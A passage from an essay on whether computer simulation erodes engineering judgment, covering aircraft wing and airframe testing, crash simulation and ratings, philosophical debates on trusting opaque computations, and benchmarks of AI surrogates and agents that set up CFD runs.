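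The contests could provide better evidence. ASME's *Verification, Validation and Uncertainty Quantification (VVUQ)* page describes challenge problems in which experts apply their methods to the same case and compare the results. Organizers could require half the teams to complete a formal assessment before submitting a prediction. They would have to choose those teams at random, because teams that volunteer for extra checking are probably more careful already.

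## What happened when cars and aircraft were designed mostly by simulation?

Car and aircraft makers have moved much of their design work onto computers since the 1980s, but they can still compare their models with the finished product because they build full-size prototypes and crash or bend them before selling anything. If simulation has eroded engineers' judgment, these final tests should keep revealing gross errors that earlier engineers would have caught at their desks, whereas if that judgment has moved into the models, most of those errors should be gone before the test.

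### Fewer wings in the tunnel

Engineers used to choose an airliner's wing by building scale models of many candidates and measuring them in a wind tunnel. With computational fluid dynamics (CFD), they can discard most candidates before building models. *Contributions of CFD to the 787*, a 2008 talk by Douglas Ball, a chief engineer at Boeing, charts this change. Boeing tested 77 wings for the 767 around 1980, 18 for the 777 and 11 for the 787, while the number of CFD runs grew about sixtyfold.

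Boeing has given other counts. In a Boeing (2003) news release, a senior vice president gave the 767 figure as "more than 50," and Boeing (2004) gave the past maximum as 60. Perhaps the counts differ because people disagreed about when a modified wing counts as a new one. The drop is at least three quarters by any of these counts.

Engineers can test fewer wings without doing less testing overall. Raj (2024), in *Effectiveness of CFD for Aircraft Design*, reports that the F-22 fighter needed more than 40,000 hours in wind tunnels and that the F-35 has had more than 48,000 since 2002. Fighters maneuver violently, which makes their airflow harder to compute than an airliner's, so their engineers still measured what they could not calculate reliably.

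Ball finished with a list of challenges, including education. He asked, without offering an answer, how engineers would develop intuition with more simulation and less testing: "where does 'gut feel' come from?"

### Cruise and stall

In cruise, air follows the surface of the wing, and CFD programs mostly agree. The AIAA Drag Prediction Workshop's *AVIATION 2024 Touch Base* (2024) shows that the seventh workshop's results were consistent up to a lift coefficient of about 0.61 and varied widely above it. The lift coefficient measures lift after adjusting for air density, speed and wing area.

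Pilots land at low speed, with the nose up and the wing's slats and flaps extended. If the angle gets too steep, air separates from the wing and lift drops, which is a stall. Lift is ½*ρV*²*SC*, where *ρ* is the air density, *V* the speed, *S* the wing area and *C* the lift coefficient. Lift has to equal weight, so the slowest speed at which the plane can fly, its stall speed, is proportional to 1/√*C* at the highest *C* the wing can reach. Suppose an airliner with a maximum coefficient of 2.5 stalls at 120 knots. A program that overestimates the coefficient by 10 percent, at 2.75, would put the stall at 120 × √(2.5/2.75), or about 114 knots, and the crew would believe they had six knots more margin above the stall than they did.

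The High Lift Prediction Workshop's *Committee Summary* (2024) compared many teams' predictions for a model airliner, measuring scatter as about 3.5 times the standard deviation of the results. For the complete landing shape, programs that average out the turbulence had a scatter of 0.097 at a low angle and 0.47 near maximum lift. Two methods that compute the larger swirls directly had a scatter of 0.19 near maximum lift but did worse than the simpler programs at the low angle. The committee wrote that scatter of this kind is "not going away over time."

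A finer mesh did not always help. One very fine mesh gave a maximum lift that was too low, while a coarser one came closer to the experiment because its user had modeled where the air over the slats turns from smooth to turbulent. In that case the engineer's choice of physics mattered more than computing power, as expected if simulation relocates judgment. The committee still doubted that the method could be truly predictive.

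At a NASA workshop in 2025, participants agreed that the detailed methods had since moved significantly toward the agency's goal of predicting maximum lift to within 5 percent. *The State of Scale-Resolving Simulations for Aircraft High-Lift Applications* (Coleman, Malik and colleagues, 2025) also reports that nobody had yet made an accurate prediction for a realistic shape that the field had not already used to check its methods, and that running the programs still took expert knowledge, particularly of meshes. *HiLiftAeroML* (2026) reports that, for a shape the field already knew well, refining a mesh from about 100 million cells to between 300 and 500 million brought the computed stall closer to a French wind-tunnel test.

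Wind tunnel tests also reveal mistakes by experienced users. Raj describes a simulation of the F-22 in which engineers used a coarse mesh on the tail fins to save computing time. The computed pressure fluctuations were far too weak and matched the tunnel data only after the engineers refined the mesh to capture the fins' small rounded edges. Raj writes that it is nearly impossible to assess such a solution without tunnel data.

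### How a crash simulation works

To simulate a car crash, engineers divide the sheet metal into millions of small flat elements, typically about 5 millimeters across. The program gives each corner of each element a share of the car's mass and starts them all moving at the speed of the crash. When the bumper meets the barrier, the program calculates how far each element has stretched or bent and how hard the metal pushes back on its corners. It divides the force on each corner by the corner's mass to get an acceleration, uses that to find the corner's speed and position a moment later, and then repeats the calculation.

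Each time step in a crash simulation has to be very short. A push travels through steel at about 5,000 meters per second, so it crosses a 5-millimeter element in a millionth of a second. If the program steps forward by more than that, its errors grow until the results become useless. A crash that lasts a tenth of a second therefore takes about 100,000 steps. Halving the element size gives four times as many elements and twice as many steps, so the simulation needs eight times the computing.

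Engineers can shorten the run by adding mass to the smallest elements. The push travels at a speed inversely proportional to the square root of the density, so making an element four times as dense allows a time step twice as long. The added mass also makes the simulated car heavier than the real one, so the engineer has to decide how much is harmless.

Engineers can also check a crash simulation by hand. A 1,500-kilogram car moving at 50 kilometers per hour, or 13.9 meters per second, has a kinetic energy of ½ × 1,500 × 13.9², or about 145,000 joules. The crushed metal must absorb nearly all of it. If the front crushes by 0.6 meters, the average force is 145,000 / 0.6, or about 242,000 newtons, and the average deceleration is about 16 times gravity. A simulation that stops the car in the same distance with half that average force contains a mistake. The hand calculation does not show which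 beam folds first, or whether it folds into the driver's legs.

In the mid-1980s the French software company ESI simulated a Volkswagen Polo hitting a wall, using a model with only a few thousand elements. By the 1990s carmakers could simulate a crash long before they had a prototype. Stefan Thomke of Harvard Business School described a BMW project in which engineers simulated 91 side impacts, then crashed two prototypes to confirm the result. Engineers had once used physical crashes to search for a good design.

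Simulation also corrected the BMW engineers' intuition about the pillar between the front and rear doors. It had folded near its base in earlier physical tests, so they assumed that reinforcing the base would help. In the simulation this made matters worse, because the pillar then folded higher up, nearer the occupant's chest and head. The engineers solved the problem by weakening the base. A team that could build only a few prototypes might never have tried that, so this is a good example of engineers learning from simulation how a structure behaves. But it is only one project, and carmakers seldom publish the prototype counts that would show how typical it was.

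### Simulated crashes in ratings and approvals

Euro NCAP, which rates the safety of new cars in Europe, has scored simulated crashes alongside physical ones under its 2026 rules. The simulations cover frontal crashes and far-side crashes, in which the impact throws an occupant across the car. They extend the rating to body sizes, seat positions and speeds that would take too many cars to test physically.

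Because the manufacturer runs the simulations, Euro NCAP checks them by requiring it to simulate crashes that a laboratory also performs. The two sets of sensor readings have to agree closely enough. ISO 18571, an international standard, scores the match between two curves from 0 to 1. Whether the simulated curve stays within a band around the measured one counts for 40 percent of the score, and timing, size and slope count for 20 percent each. A curve that scored 0.8, 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5 on these would get 0.32 + 0.18 + 0.14 + 0.10, or 0.74, which the standard rates as fair. A simulated curve can score well and still miss the brief peak that breaks a rib, so somebody has to look at the curves as well as the score.

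Governments have relied less on simulation. In the European Union, an authority must approve a new model before the manufacturer can sell it. The EU's 2018 framework regulation lets manufacturers use simulation for certain listed requirements if they first show that its results agree with physical tests. A United Nations regulation accepts simulated rollovers for buses, but UN rules still specify physical crashes for the main frontal and side impact tests. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own cars by any method they choose, and the government buys some of the cars and crash-tests them.

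Aviation regulators also accept analysis more readily once a physical test has shown how accurate it is. The clearest example is what they allowed after an airframe broke too early.

### Four airframes under load

To certify an airliner, the manufacturer bends a complete airframe in a test rig. The limit load is the greatest load the plane is expected to meet in service. The structure has to hold 1.5 times that, called the ultimate load, for at least three seconds. The table lists the three tests that surprised the manufacturers, along with the original 777's test for comparison.

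| Test | What gave way | Load, as a multiple of the limit load | Compared with the 1.5 target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boeing 777, 1995 | Wings | 1.54 | 2.7% above |
| Airbus A380, 2006 | Wing | Between 1.45 and 1.5 | Up to 3.3% below |
| Boeing 787, 2009 | Joint between wing and body | Just over 1.0, by one account | About a third below |
| Boeing 777X, 2019 | Fuselage skin behind the wing | 1.48 | 1.3% below |

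The A380's wing ruptured during a test in Toulouse in February 2006. HeraldNet's *A380 wing tests* quotes Alain Garcia, Airbus's head of engineering, as saying the company had "no margin at ultimate load." AIN's *Airbus thinks it has overcome A380 structural test failure* (2006) links this to Airbus's efforts to save weight. If the calculations put the breaking point almost exactly at the target, the prediction was off by the amount the wing fell short, about 3 percent at most. By comparison, half the entries in the Toronto slab contest were at least 50 percent too high.

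Boeing's 777X came even closer. In a September 2019 test, engineers had bent its wings up more than 28 feet when the skin along the bottom of the fuselage buckled and the pressurized cabin burst open. The Columbian's *Boeing 777X's fuselage tears open in test* reports that Boeing had raised the cabin pressure beyond normal levels, which the test doesn't usually require, so the combined conditions may have been harsher than those the rule specifies.

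Errors of 1 or 3 percent are too small to catch with a hand check, and these mattered because the designers had left so little margin. Designers add metal when they doubt a calculation, and accurate simulation gives them the confidence to remove it until an ordinary error is enough to make the structure fail a test. Airbus fitted a strengthening package as an interim fix, according to Kingsley-Jones, and its parent company's chief told FlightGlobal that Airbus would not repeat the test. According to The Columbian, regulators would probably let Boeing prove its repair by analysis.

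The 787 had a more serious problem. In May 2009 Boeing was bending the wings of its test airframe when strain gauges gave readings that did not match the model. Layers of the composite material had separated where the wing meets the body, at the ends of the long rods that stiffen the wing's upper skin. Gates, in *Dreamliner deferred*, cites an engineer who said the damage occurred just beyond the limit load. FlightGlobal reports that the wings had already carried 120 to 130 percent of the limit load in April. Either the damage began at a higher load than the engineer thought, or the April test did not reveal it. Even if the joint was sound up to 130 percent, it fell 13 percent short of the target, a shortfall several times the A380's.

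Any of several problems could have produced a gross error without a decline in anyone's judgment. The ends of the rods may have been hard to model, like the sharp corner of the notched bracket. Boeing had less experience with composite wings than with aluminum ones. The joint connected parts from two Japanese companies, Mitsubishi and Fuji, although Boeing was responsible for how they met. Critics of the division of labor would expect trouble at such a boundary. Boeing also needed to save weight. One source told FlightGlobal that an earlier problem with the 787's center wing box arose after the program adopted risky weight reductions without supporting test data.

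Boeing's first analysis of the strain readings suggested that the plane could still fly, as Pat Shanahan, who ran its airplane programs, conceded in AIN's *More Delays for Boeing 787* (2009). In mid-June executives at the Paris air show were still promising a first flight by the end of the month. More detailed analysis then narrowed the range of safe speeds and maneuvers so much that test flights would have been pointless, and on June 23 Boeing announced a postponement. Workers reinforced the joint with titanium, and Boeing repeated the limit-load test before clearing the plane to fly in December (Boeing 2009). The engineers of the Hartford roof had also seen a measurement that contradicted their analysis, but they accepted the discrepancy. Boeing's engineers kept investigating theirs, which is the kind of judgment Ferguson wanted, but they needed the strain gauges to reveal it.

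### What the safety and cost records show

Neither industry's safety record settles the dispute. In the United States, road deaths fell from about 5.5 per 100 million vehicle miles in 1966 to about 2.1 in 1990, mostly before carmakers routinely simulated whole cars. The rate reached about 1.1 in 2014 and was back near 1.3 in 2023. Seat belts and stricter drunk-driving laws explain part of the long decline, and speeding and distracted drivers explain part of the recent rise. These other causes make it hard to isolate any effect of simulation on the cars themselves.

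Airline accidents have also become much rarer, but engines, warning systems and pilot training improved over the same decades. The worst recent design failure led to two Boeing 737 MAX crashes that killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. The crashes came from flight-control software that acted on a single sensor and from wrong assumptions about how pilots would respond, and a wing-bending test would not have exposed either problem.

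Raj notes that a Boeing 707 sold for $4.3 million in 1955 and that the average price of a 777-9 was nearly $442 million in 2022. Consumer prices rose about elevenfold in that time, so the real price rose roughly ninefold. Simulation did not make aircraft cheap, but these prices don't show whether it lowered costs, because the 777-9 is far larger, flies farther, and might have cost still more without simulation.

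### How much did the tests catch?

Both industries kept testing, so their good safety record cannot be credited only to engineers who kept their judgment and learned to use it on models. Boeing performed more than 100,000 smaller tests on the 787 besides the full-scale ones, so the plane was never designed by simulation alone. Different tests also found different kinds of problems. A full-scale fatigue test, which loads an airframe repeatedly to imitate years of flying, revealed cracks in the front spar of the A380's wing, according to EASA's *AD 2012-0089R1*, a safety order from the European regulator. The 2006 bending test could not have found those cracks.

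Physical tests may therefore have caught many of the errors that people on both sides of the dispute would say judgment caught. If so, engineers in these industries could have lost some of their feel for structures without much effect on the accident figures. The tests also taught engineers. A team that measured 77 wings saw many more of its expectations fail than a team that measured 11, unless simulations surprised the second team just as often and were right when they did, as happened at BMW.

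This protection depends on having a prototype to break. Carmakers and aircraft makers can spread the cost of a prototype over thousands of cars or hundreds of planes. The owner of a roof or an offshore platform usually buys only one, and the first full test of the tricell walls on the Sleipner A platform sank it.

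## When is it reasonable to trust a computation nobody can follow?

Engineers can seldom test a prototype of a bridge or roof to failure. They still have to sign the design, often relying on the output of a commercial program written by strangers. Philosophers of science have argued since the 1990s about what could make this trust reasonable. Most had scientific simulations in mind, so it helps to apply their answers to a single bridge.

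Suppose the bridge crosses a river in two spans of 30 meters, and its steel girders run unbroken over a pier in the middle. They carry 100 kilonewtons per meter, or 6,000 kilonewtons in all, roughly the weight of 600 tonnes. The program calculates that the pier takes 3,750 kilonewtons, each end support takes 1,125, and the largest bending moment, 11,250 kilonewton-meters, is over the pier.

### Thirty thousand years of arithmetic

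A detailed model of this bridge might have 100,000 unknown displacements, and solving for them takes roughly 100 billion arithmetic operations. A person who did one every ten seconds without stopping would need more than 30,000 years.

In *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, Humphreys (2009) calls a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if that person does not then know all of its "epistemically relevant elements," roughly the steps that matter for justifying the result. The process is *essentially* opaque if human limits prevent the person from ever knowing them all. He thinks most computational science is opaque in this stronger sense.

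Commercial programs are also opaque in a milder way, because their makers usually keep the code secret, but publishing the code would fix that. The philosopher Julian Newman goes further and blames opacity on bad software engineering, since people can find and correct the errors in a well-organized program. Durán and Formanek (2018) reply in *Grounds for trust* that good software engineering also creates opacity, because programmers deliberately hide the details of one layer from people working on another. And tidier code would not shorten the 30,000 years.

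Humphreys concludes that computational methods "push humans away from the centre of the epistemological enterprise." Philosophers had always asked what people can know, but machines now do part of the work of producing knowledge. He distinguishes a fully automated science from the present "hybrid" one, in which people still have to understand and apply the results, as they do with the bridge.

If he is right, no training could let an engineer follow this calculation line by line, as one could with moment distribution, so part of the loss described in the erosion claim affects every engineer. But his definition is about the process, and an engineer can often test a result without following the process. The three reported support forces add up to 6,000 kilonewtons, as they should. They would also do so if someone had wrongly modeled the girders as two separate spans, with 3,000 on the pier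 and 1,500 at each end. To notice that mistake, the engineer has to know that an unbroken girder puts more load on the middle support than two separate spans would.

### Why a match is not a proof

Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994) argued in *Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences* that nobody can strictly verify or validate a numerical model of a natural system. They used "verify" to mean showing that a model is true, which is possible only in a closed system such as formal logic. A groundwater model is open because it depends on rock properties that hydrologists can measure at only a few points, and on assumptions about the rock between those points.

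"Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences" gives the example of a writer who promises to stay home and revise a paper if it rains. Finding the writer at home doesn't prove that it is raining, since the writer may have stayed in for another reason. Likewise, a model may match the measurements for the wrong reasons. Two errors can cancel each other, and often nobody can tell that they have.

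The same thing can happen on the bridge. Suppose the girders are 16 percent less stiff than the model assumes, but the bearings are stiff with rust and dirt, which cuts the sag by 16 percent. When the engineer parks loaded trucks on the bridge before it opens, the two errors cancel and it sags exactly as the program predicted. After a maintenance crew frees the bearings, the bridge will sag 19 percent more than predicted under the same load.

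Oreskes and colleagues also point out that modelers commonly adjust a model until it fits past data, which is little evidence that it will predict the future. They cite a review of five studies that checked old groundwater predictions. None of the models had predicted accurately.

A bridge is a much less open system than an aquifer, because steel mills work to a specification and engineers choose shapes whose behavior they know well. The riverbed under the pier, though, is still a natural system. Oreskes and colleagues accept that observations can confirm a model by degrees, and they consider models most useful for challenging what people already believe. In a note, they commend the honesty of some hydrologists who wanted only "engineering confidence", not certainty, which is about what a bridge engineer can hope for.

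In *The Reliability of Computer Predictions*, Babuška and Oden (2006) argue that people can verify a computation, in the engineering sense of checking that it solves the model's equations correctly, with a high degree of confidence. They see validation, which checks the model against reality, as the major bottleneck. This fits the claim that simulation relocates judgment, since the engineer's hardest decisions are then about the riverbed and the bearings rather than the arithmetic.

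### Is any of this new?

The philosopher Eric Winsberg studied how physicists build simulations. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer Simulations in Science* (2013, substantially revised February 2026), he found that a simulation usually starts from an accepted theory but also depends on approximations, coding tricks and deliberate fictions. Scientists often run simulations where they have few measurements to check the results against. He argued that years of successful use justify confidence in the techniques, much as they do for laboratory instruments.

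For example, the simple elements in structural software are too stiff, so many programs calculate each element's stiffness a little less exactly than they could, which makes the model more flexible. Engineers adopted this technique, called reduced integration, before mathematicians had fully explained why it works. An engineer who uses it on the bridge is relying on its track record.

But a track record covers only the conditions it comes from. Engineers had used the old American formula for shear in concrete for decades when it gave a wrong prediction for the Toronto slab. Someone needed to recognize that the slab lay outside that record, and Winsberg does not explain how a user would do so.

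In their 2009 paper *The Philosophy of Simulation*, Frigg and Reiss reply that simulations "raise few if any new philosophical problems." In their view, the engineer faces two old questions. The first is whether the program's answer is close enough to the true solution of the equations, which is a mathematical question once someone has decided how close is close enough. The second is whether the equations represent the bridge well enough, which is just as much a question for a model on paper or a scale model in a wind tunnel.

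Winsberg answers that people can't always separate the two. Lenhard gives the example of an early simulation of the atmosphere that broke down after a few simulated weeks. Akio Arakawa made such models stable by treating the air's kinetic energy as constant, although friction turns some of it into heat in the real atmosphere. It makes little sense to ask whether the computer solved the "right" equations accurately when someone chose the equations to keep the computation stable. Frigg and Reiss concede part of this. If a model on paper disagrees with the data, its assumptions must be wrong, but if a simulation disagrees, the fault may be in the assumptions, the computation or both. If it agrees, errors in each may have canceled, as they did on the coarsest mesh in the vehicle drag example. Frigg and Reiss consider this a new instance of an old problem in the philosophy of science.

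Frigg and Reiss have the stronger argument in the case of the bridge. The equations for girders under steady loads are well established, and a textbook gives the exact force on the middle support of two equal spans as 1.25 times the load on one span, which is 3,750 kilonewtons here. The engineer can therefore check the computation separately from the model. Wind flowing around the deck of a long suspension bridge is closer to Winsberg's cases, because the choices of turbulence model and mesh affect each other.

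Humphreys objects that this account leaves out the practical side of simulation. He lists the limits computing power puts on a model, old code that is hard to extend, the choice of finite elements, and the need to give programmers "substantial amounts of authority." An engineer who buys a program gives that authority to people the engineer will never meet. Petroski had the same worry about bought software, and it applies whether or not philosophers consider the problem new.

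### Trust the process if it is reliable

Durán and Formanek accept that nobody can survey the computation, but they argue that someone is still justified in believing a simulation's result if the simulation is a reliable process. They call this view computational reliabilism and adapt it from the philosopher Alvin Goldman, who held that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. His example is an espresso machine. If a reliable machine made today's good cup, tomorrow's will probably be good too, and the drinker doesn't have to understand the machine.

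They name four sources of evidence that it is. For the bridge, they would be:

- **verification and validation:** the maker's tests of the program against known solutions, and comparisons with measured bridges
- **robustness:** whether models built differently give the same answer
- **track record:** how the program has done on earlier jobs, including its failures
- **expert knowledge:** what experienced engineers think of it

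Robustness requires agreement between different kinds of models, not just a repeat of the same analysis. Durán and Formanek describe two simulations of influenza in Italy, one that followed individual people and one that followed whole populations moving through a transport network, and they take the agreement between them as evidence for both. Checking a bridge analysis with a second program that uses the same drawings gives weaker evidence. If both programs treat the pier as immovable, their agreement won't reveal errors caused by movement in the riverbed.

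Durán and Formanek rank expert knowledge as a weak source of trust by itself, because one expert's opinion can be idiosyncratic. Gainsburg found nearly the opposite view among structural engineers, while the credibility frameworks are closer to Durán and Formanek's view.

If reliability is enough to justify trusting a computation, the claim that simulation erodes engineering judgment is much weaker. An engineer with a poor feel for structures could reasonably sign off on a bridge design, much as a passenger can reasonably board an aircraft without knowing how to fly it. The profession would need reliable software and good records more than insight in each engineer.

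However, much depends on what counts as the process. If it is only the program, even an excellent record does not show whether this engineer entered the right supports. If it includes the person who builds the model, the engineer's judgment must also be reliable. Durán takes the wider view. *Beyond transparency* (Durán, 2025) counts experts' competence and the culture of a research field among the indicators of reliability. *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* (Durán, 2025) includes the setting in which people design, use and maintain an algorithm. On this view, reliabilism is compatible with the relocation claim and even depends on it, because a firm whose engineers choose supports badly does not have a reliable process, however good its software is.

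### Does software inherit trust from experts?

Some philosophers suggest that people may rely on simulations as they rely on their eyes and on what others tell them, without first proving that the source is reliable. Anouk Barberousse and Marion Vorms argue that a simulation's output is justified through a chain that starts with the experts who build the simulation and the mathematics they use.

Symons and Alvarado (2019) argue in *Epistemic Entitlements and the Practice of Computer Simulation* that trust in simulations should rest on empirical evidence, good engineering practice and established theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains one of their reasons by comparing programs to people. Nobody trusts a stranger's algebra just because algebra is sound; the stranger has to have shown some ability at it. Similarly, a structural analysis program needs its own evidence of reliability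 even if structural mechanics is sound and the programmers are skilled, because errors can enter at each stage between the theory and the running code.

The engineer should therefore ask whether anyone has tested this version of the program, with these elements, on continuous girders, rather than rely on the maker's fame. Similarly, the software's good reputation does not show that a model built with it is reliable. The engineers who asked Hess's mailing list for a program were assuming that it did.

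*Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results* applies a similar standard to people who are responsible for a system's errors, arguing that they cannot simply assume the results are correct, because a mistake may have serious moral and legal consequences. Oreskes and colleagues report that an American court took a comparable view in 1986, when it found the government liable for using a computer model to set limits on power plant emissions without making any effort to learn whether the model was reliable.

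Reliabilists could accept all this and say that tests and records are what they recommend. A more troubling objection for them is that such evidence may not add up to an error rate. John Symons and Jack Horner point out that software is full of branches, where the program does one thing or another depending on the data. Thirty independent yes-or-no branches give more than a billion possible paths, far too many to test. Testers also can't safely check just a sample, as they would with bolts from a factory, because errors in software need not be spread evenly, and one path can be badly wrong even when the paths close to it are correct.

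This is less of a concern for the bridge, since thousands of firms run similar girders through the same few paths in the program every week. The concern is greater for an unusual bridge, which may use parts of the program that few people have ever used.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Alvarado argued in 2025 that people judging an instrument need to know how it fails as well as how often it succeeds. Engineering experience supports this. An engineer who knows only that a program is right 99.9 percent of the time has no reason to doubt one number more than another, but one who also knows that skewed elements distort shear near a support will know to doubt the shear values there.

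### Learning a model by changing it

Johannes Lenhard argues in *Calculated Surprises* (2019) that people can understand a model without following its computation, by changing it, watching what happens and gradually learning to anticipate what it will do. On this account, understanding a model is more like a driver's knowledge of a car than a mathematician's knowledge of a proof.

The bridge engineer can lower the pier by 4 centimeters in the model, as if the river had washed out some of the ground beneath it. With girders of a plausible stiffness, the load on the pier falls from 3,750 kilonewtons to about 3,560, and the largest moment within each span rises by 17 percent, from about 6,300 kilonewton-meters to 7,400. The engineer has learned how settlement would affect the design without inspecting any of the 100 billion operations.

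The experiment can also expose a gross error. If someone had modeled the girders as two separate spans, lowering the pier would only tilt them, and the moments wouldn't change. An engineer who expected a change would look for the reason. Adding up the support forces could not reveal that mistake.

This is the philosophical version of MacLeod's case for questioning models, and the best support in this debate for the idea that engineers can develop judgment on a screen. The MIT students who experimented with trusses learned the way Lenhard describes. But they learned how the model behaves, which is not always how the bridge behaves, and an engineer also has to think of lowering the pier.

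### Rare errors and the people who notice them

Suppose that one analysis in a thousand contains a gross error, and that an engineer signs 20 analyses a year for 30 years. The engineer then has about a 45 percent chance of signing at least one analysis with a gross error over that career. If the engineer's own checks catch nine out of ten such errors, the chance falls to about 6 percent.

In 2020, Humphreys based an objection to reliabilism on this kind of error. He argued that a single serious enough error can justify withdrawing trust from a system even though it barely changes the success rate. Durán calls this a real challenge and answers it by asking whether the evidence of reliability held only under certain conditions, was the wrong kind of evidence, or lacked something necessary.

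The European rocket Ariane 5 broke up about 37 seconds into its first flight in 1996. Its guidance software came from Ariane 4, where it had worked. The new rocket flew a different path and reached a horizontal velocity too large for the space the program had set aside to store it. Engineers run a similar risk when they reuse the computer model of their last bridge on a longer one.

When conditions change, Durán recommends suspending trust in the system until someone restores the old conditions or adapts the software to the new ones. This is good advice for an engineer who can tell that the conditions have changed. He also suggests running the program again to see whether an error recurs, as a way to separate bad luck from a real fault. That helps little with the bridge, because a structural program normally gives the same output for the same input. A misplaced hinge will produce the same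 wrong moment every time, and repeating the run won't show that it is wrong.

Bridge designers can easily use the wrong kind of evidence too. A careful mesh study shows that the program has solved the equations well, but it doesn't show that the supports are right. When evidence is missing, Durán relies on debate among people who know the field, and sometimes lets their verdict override the other indicators. He describes this as "a partial return to a human-centric epistemology." In 2018 he and Formanek had ranked expertise as a weak source of reliability, but in the later paper he relies on it most in the cases that the stronger sources miss. The two positions are consistent if a community is less idiosyncratic than a single expert and still includes people with the judgment to object.

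London's Millennium Bridge shows that evidence can be missing even when engineers use a program correctly. When the footbridge opened in June 2000, the crowd set it swaying sideways. People on a moving deck adjust their steps to keep their balance, which pushes the deck further. The bridge closed two days later and did not reopen until 2002, after engineers fitted dampers. The design codes of the time did not cover this force, so a better-tested program, or a second one working from the same loads, would also have left it out. Researchers had described the effect on a footbridge in Japan several years earlier. To include the force, someone on the design team would have had to know of that research or imagine how a crowd walks on a moving deck.

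## What is left for the engineer when AI sets up the simulation?

The relocation claim assumes that a person still chooses the supports and the mesh and reads the output. AI software now does much of that work. Some tools predict a simulation's results without running it, and others build a model from a written request, run it and write up the results.

### Predicting a result without solving the equations

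A surrogate model is a fast approximation that engineers fit to the results of many earlier simulations. Car designers want one because they compare hundreds of shapes for drag and lift, and a single detailed CFD run can take hours. A surrogate takes seconds or less, according to *Measuring and Improving Transfer of Neural Surrogates for Vehicle Aerodynamics* (Nerrise, Busch and colleagues, 2026).

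To build a neural network that predicts a car's drag, engineers simulate several hundred versions of the car and store the pressure and friction at many points on each body. The network is a formula with many adjustable values, and training changes them until its predictions closely match the stored results. The engineers then test it on versions they held back. For a new shape, the network predicts pressure and friction over the surface, and adding these up gives the drag. It doesn't solve the flow equations on a mesh, so an engineer can't estimate its error by comparing results from three meshes.

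Even a straight line can be a surrogate. Suppose an engineer calculates the largest moment in hinged roof beams of 20, 25, 30, 35 and 40 feet, all carrying 200 pounds per foot, and finds the best-fit line for the five results. For 30 feet the line gives 23,750 foot-pounds, 6 percent above the true 22,500. For 60 feet it gives 68,750, when the true moment is 90,000. For 10 feet it gives minus 6,250. The negative moment is obviously wrong, but 68,750 looks plausible.

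Neural networks can fit far more complicated patterns than a line, but they too have little to guide them beyond their training data. Nerrise and colleagues at Siemens trained five networks on simulated versions of one sedan, then tested them on other vehicles. The network that did best on sedans like those it had trained on had a pressure error of 0.037 on them, 0.845 on sport utility vehicles and 1.271 on a varied set of production-style cars. It was the worst of the five on that varied set, so its error on familiar shapes was a misleading guide to choosing a network for new ones.

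The simulations also differed in air speed, which was 38.9 meters per second for the sedans and 50 for the SUVs. The higher speed would put 65 percent more pressure on the same body. Unless someone has allowed for this, a network's predictions can be wrong in new conditions even for a familiar shape.

The usual remedy is to run a few simulations of the new kind of vehicle and continue the training. Doing this with ten SUV simulations cut the error of the network that had been best on sedans to 0.081, but an identical network trained from scratch on the same ten reached 0.067. Over all their comparisons, Nerrise and colleagues found that continued training beat training from scratch less than half the time and made the networks worse on the original sedans. Mixing relevant old simulations into the new training reduced that decline in 77 of 80 settings.

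Software can warn that a shape is unfamiliar by measuring the average gap between its surface and that of the closest training car. An engineer still has to decide how large a gap is acceptable and whether the training simulations assumed the right conditions. For car bodies, these decisions are now most of what the engineer adds to each prediction.

### From a written request to a finished run

A language model is an AI system that reads and writes text, including computer code. An agent is a language model connected to tools that let it run commands and use the results to choose its next step.

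Suppose an engineer asks an agent how windy the pavement will be beside a planned apartment block. The agent writes input files for a CFD program that specify the shape of the block, the mesh, the incoming wind, the turbulence model and the solver settings. It then runs the program, and if the run stops with an error, it reads the message, edits a file and tries again. When a run finishes, the agent extracts the wind speeds at head height and writes a report.

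Shi and Zhang (2026), in *What Do CAE Simulation Agents Really Need Beyond a Generic Harness?*, measured how much repeated attempts help. They gave 110 flow problems for OpenFOAM, a free CFD program, to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The agent got 71.8 percent right when it could call OpenFOAM only twice, usually once to build the mesh and once to solve, and 96.4 percent right with ten calls.

This loop depends on error messages, so the agent gets no signal about mistakes that don't stop the run. OpenFOAM will stop on a broken mesh file, but it will run with a wind that blows equally fast at every height. A structural program will likewise analyze a roof with the snowdrift load left out.

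### Runs that finish and runs that are right

*CFDLLMBench* (2025) reports that the best agent ran 84 percent of a set of basic OpenFOAM cases but succeeded on only 34 percent, because many of the computed flows were inaccurate.

Shi and Zhang report 96.4 percent on what appear to be the same 110 cases, counting only flows that closely match a reference solution. That is rapid progress, but the cases are adapted from OpenFOAM's official tutorials, and the agent had to read the relevant tutorial first. Without tutorials it got 80.9 percent. Some failures occurred because the agent copied every tutorial setting when the request implied a different boundary condition. On 15 problems for the commercial program COMSOL, where answers had to be within 10 percent, the best agents solved only five.

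Another 2026 test, *Your Simulation Runs but Solves the Wrong Physics* by Song, Liu and colleagues, used 220 problems that combine effects such as heat and stress, each with a correct input file written by experts. The researchers' software worked out which equations an agent's file represented and compared them with the expert's. When agents repaired their files using only error messages, about 40 percent of all the cases ran with the wrong physics. The mistakes included missing heat sources and wrong boundary or starting conditions. Telling the agents which equations didn't match cut the share to between 28 and 31 percent. The software did not check the mesh or the accuracy of the solution, so some of the files it passed could still give bad results.

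Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does a completed simulation run mean a usable urban wind result*, tested an agent on 30 urban wind tasks using a low-cost model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. The agent earned at least the 60 points available for complete files and records on 28 tasks. It earned credit on only six tasks for numbers that a separate program could recalculate from the raw output.

| Study | Model | Cases | Ran | Judged right |
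|---|---|---|---|---|
| *CFDLLMBench* | Best agent tested in 2025 | 110 flow cases | 84% | 34% |
| Song and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 220 mixed-physics cases | 83% | 43% |
| Qu and colleagues | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 30 urban wind tasks | 93% | 20%, at least in part |
| Shi and Zhang | Claude Opus 4.6 | 110 flow cases | Not given | 96% |

The definitions of both columns differ between studies. Song and colleagues counted a case as running if the solver started without an early error. For Qu and colleagues, the "ran" column shows tasks with complete files and records.

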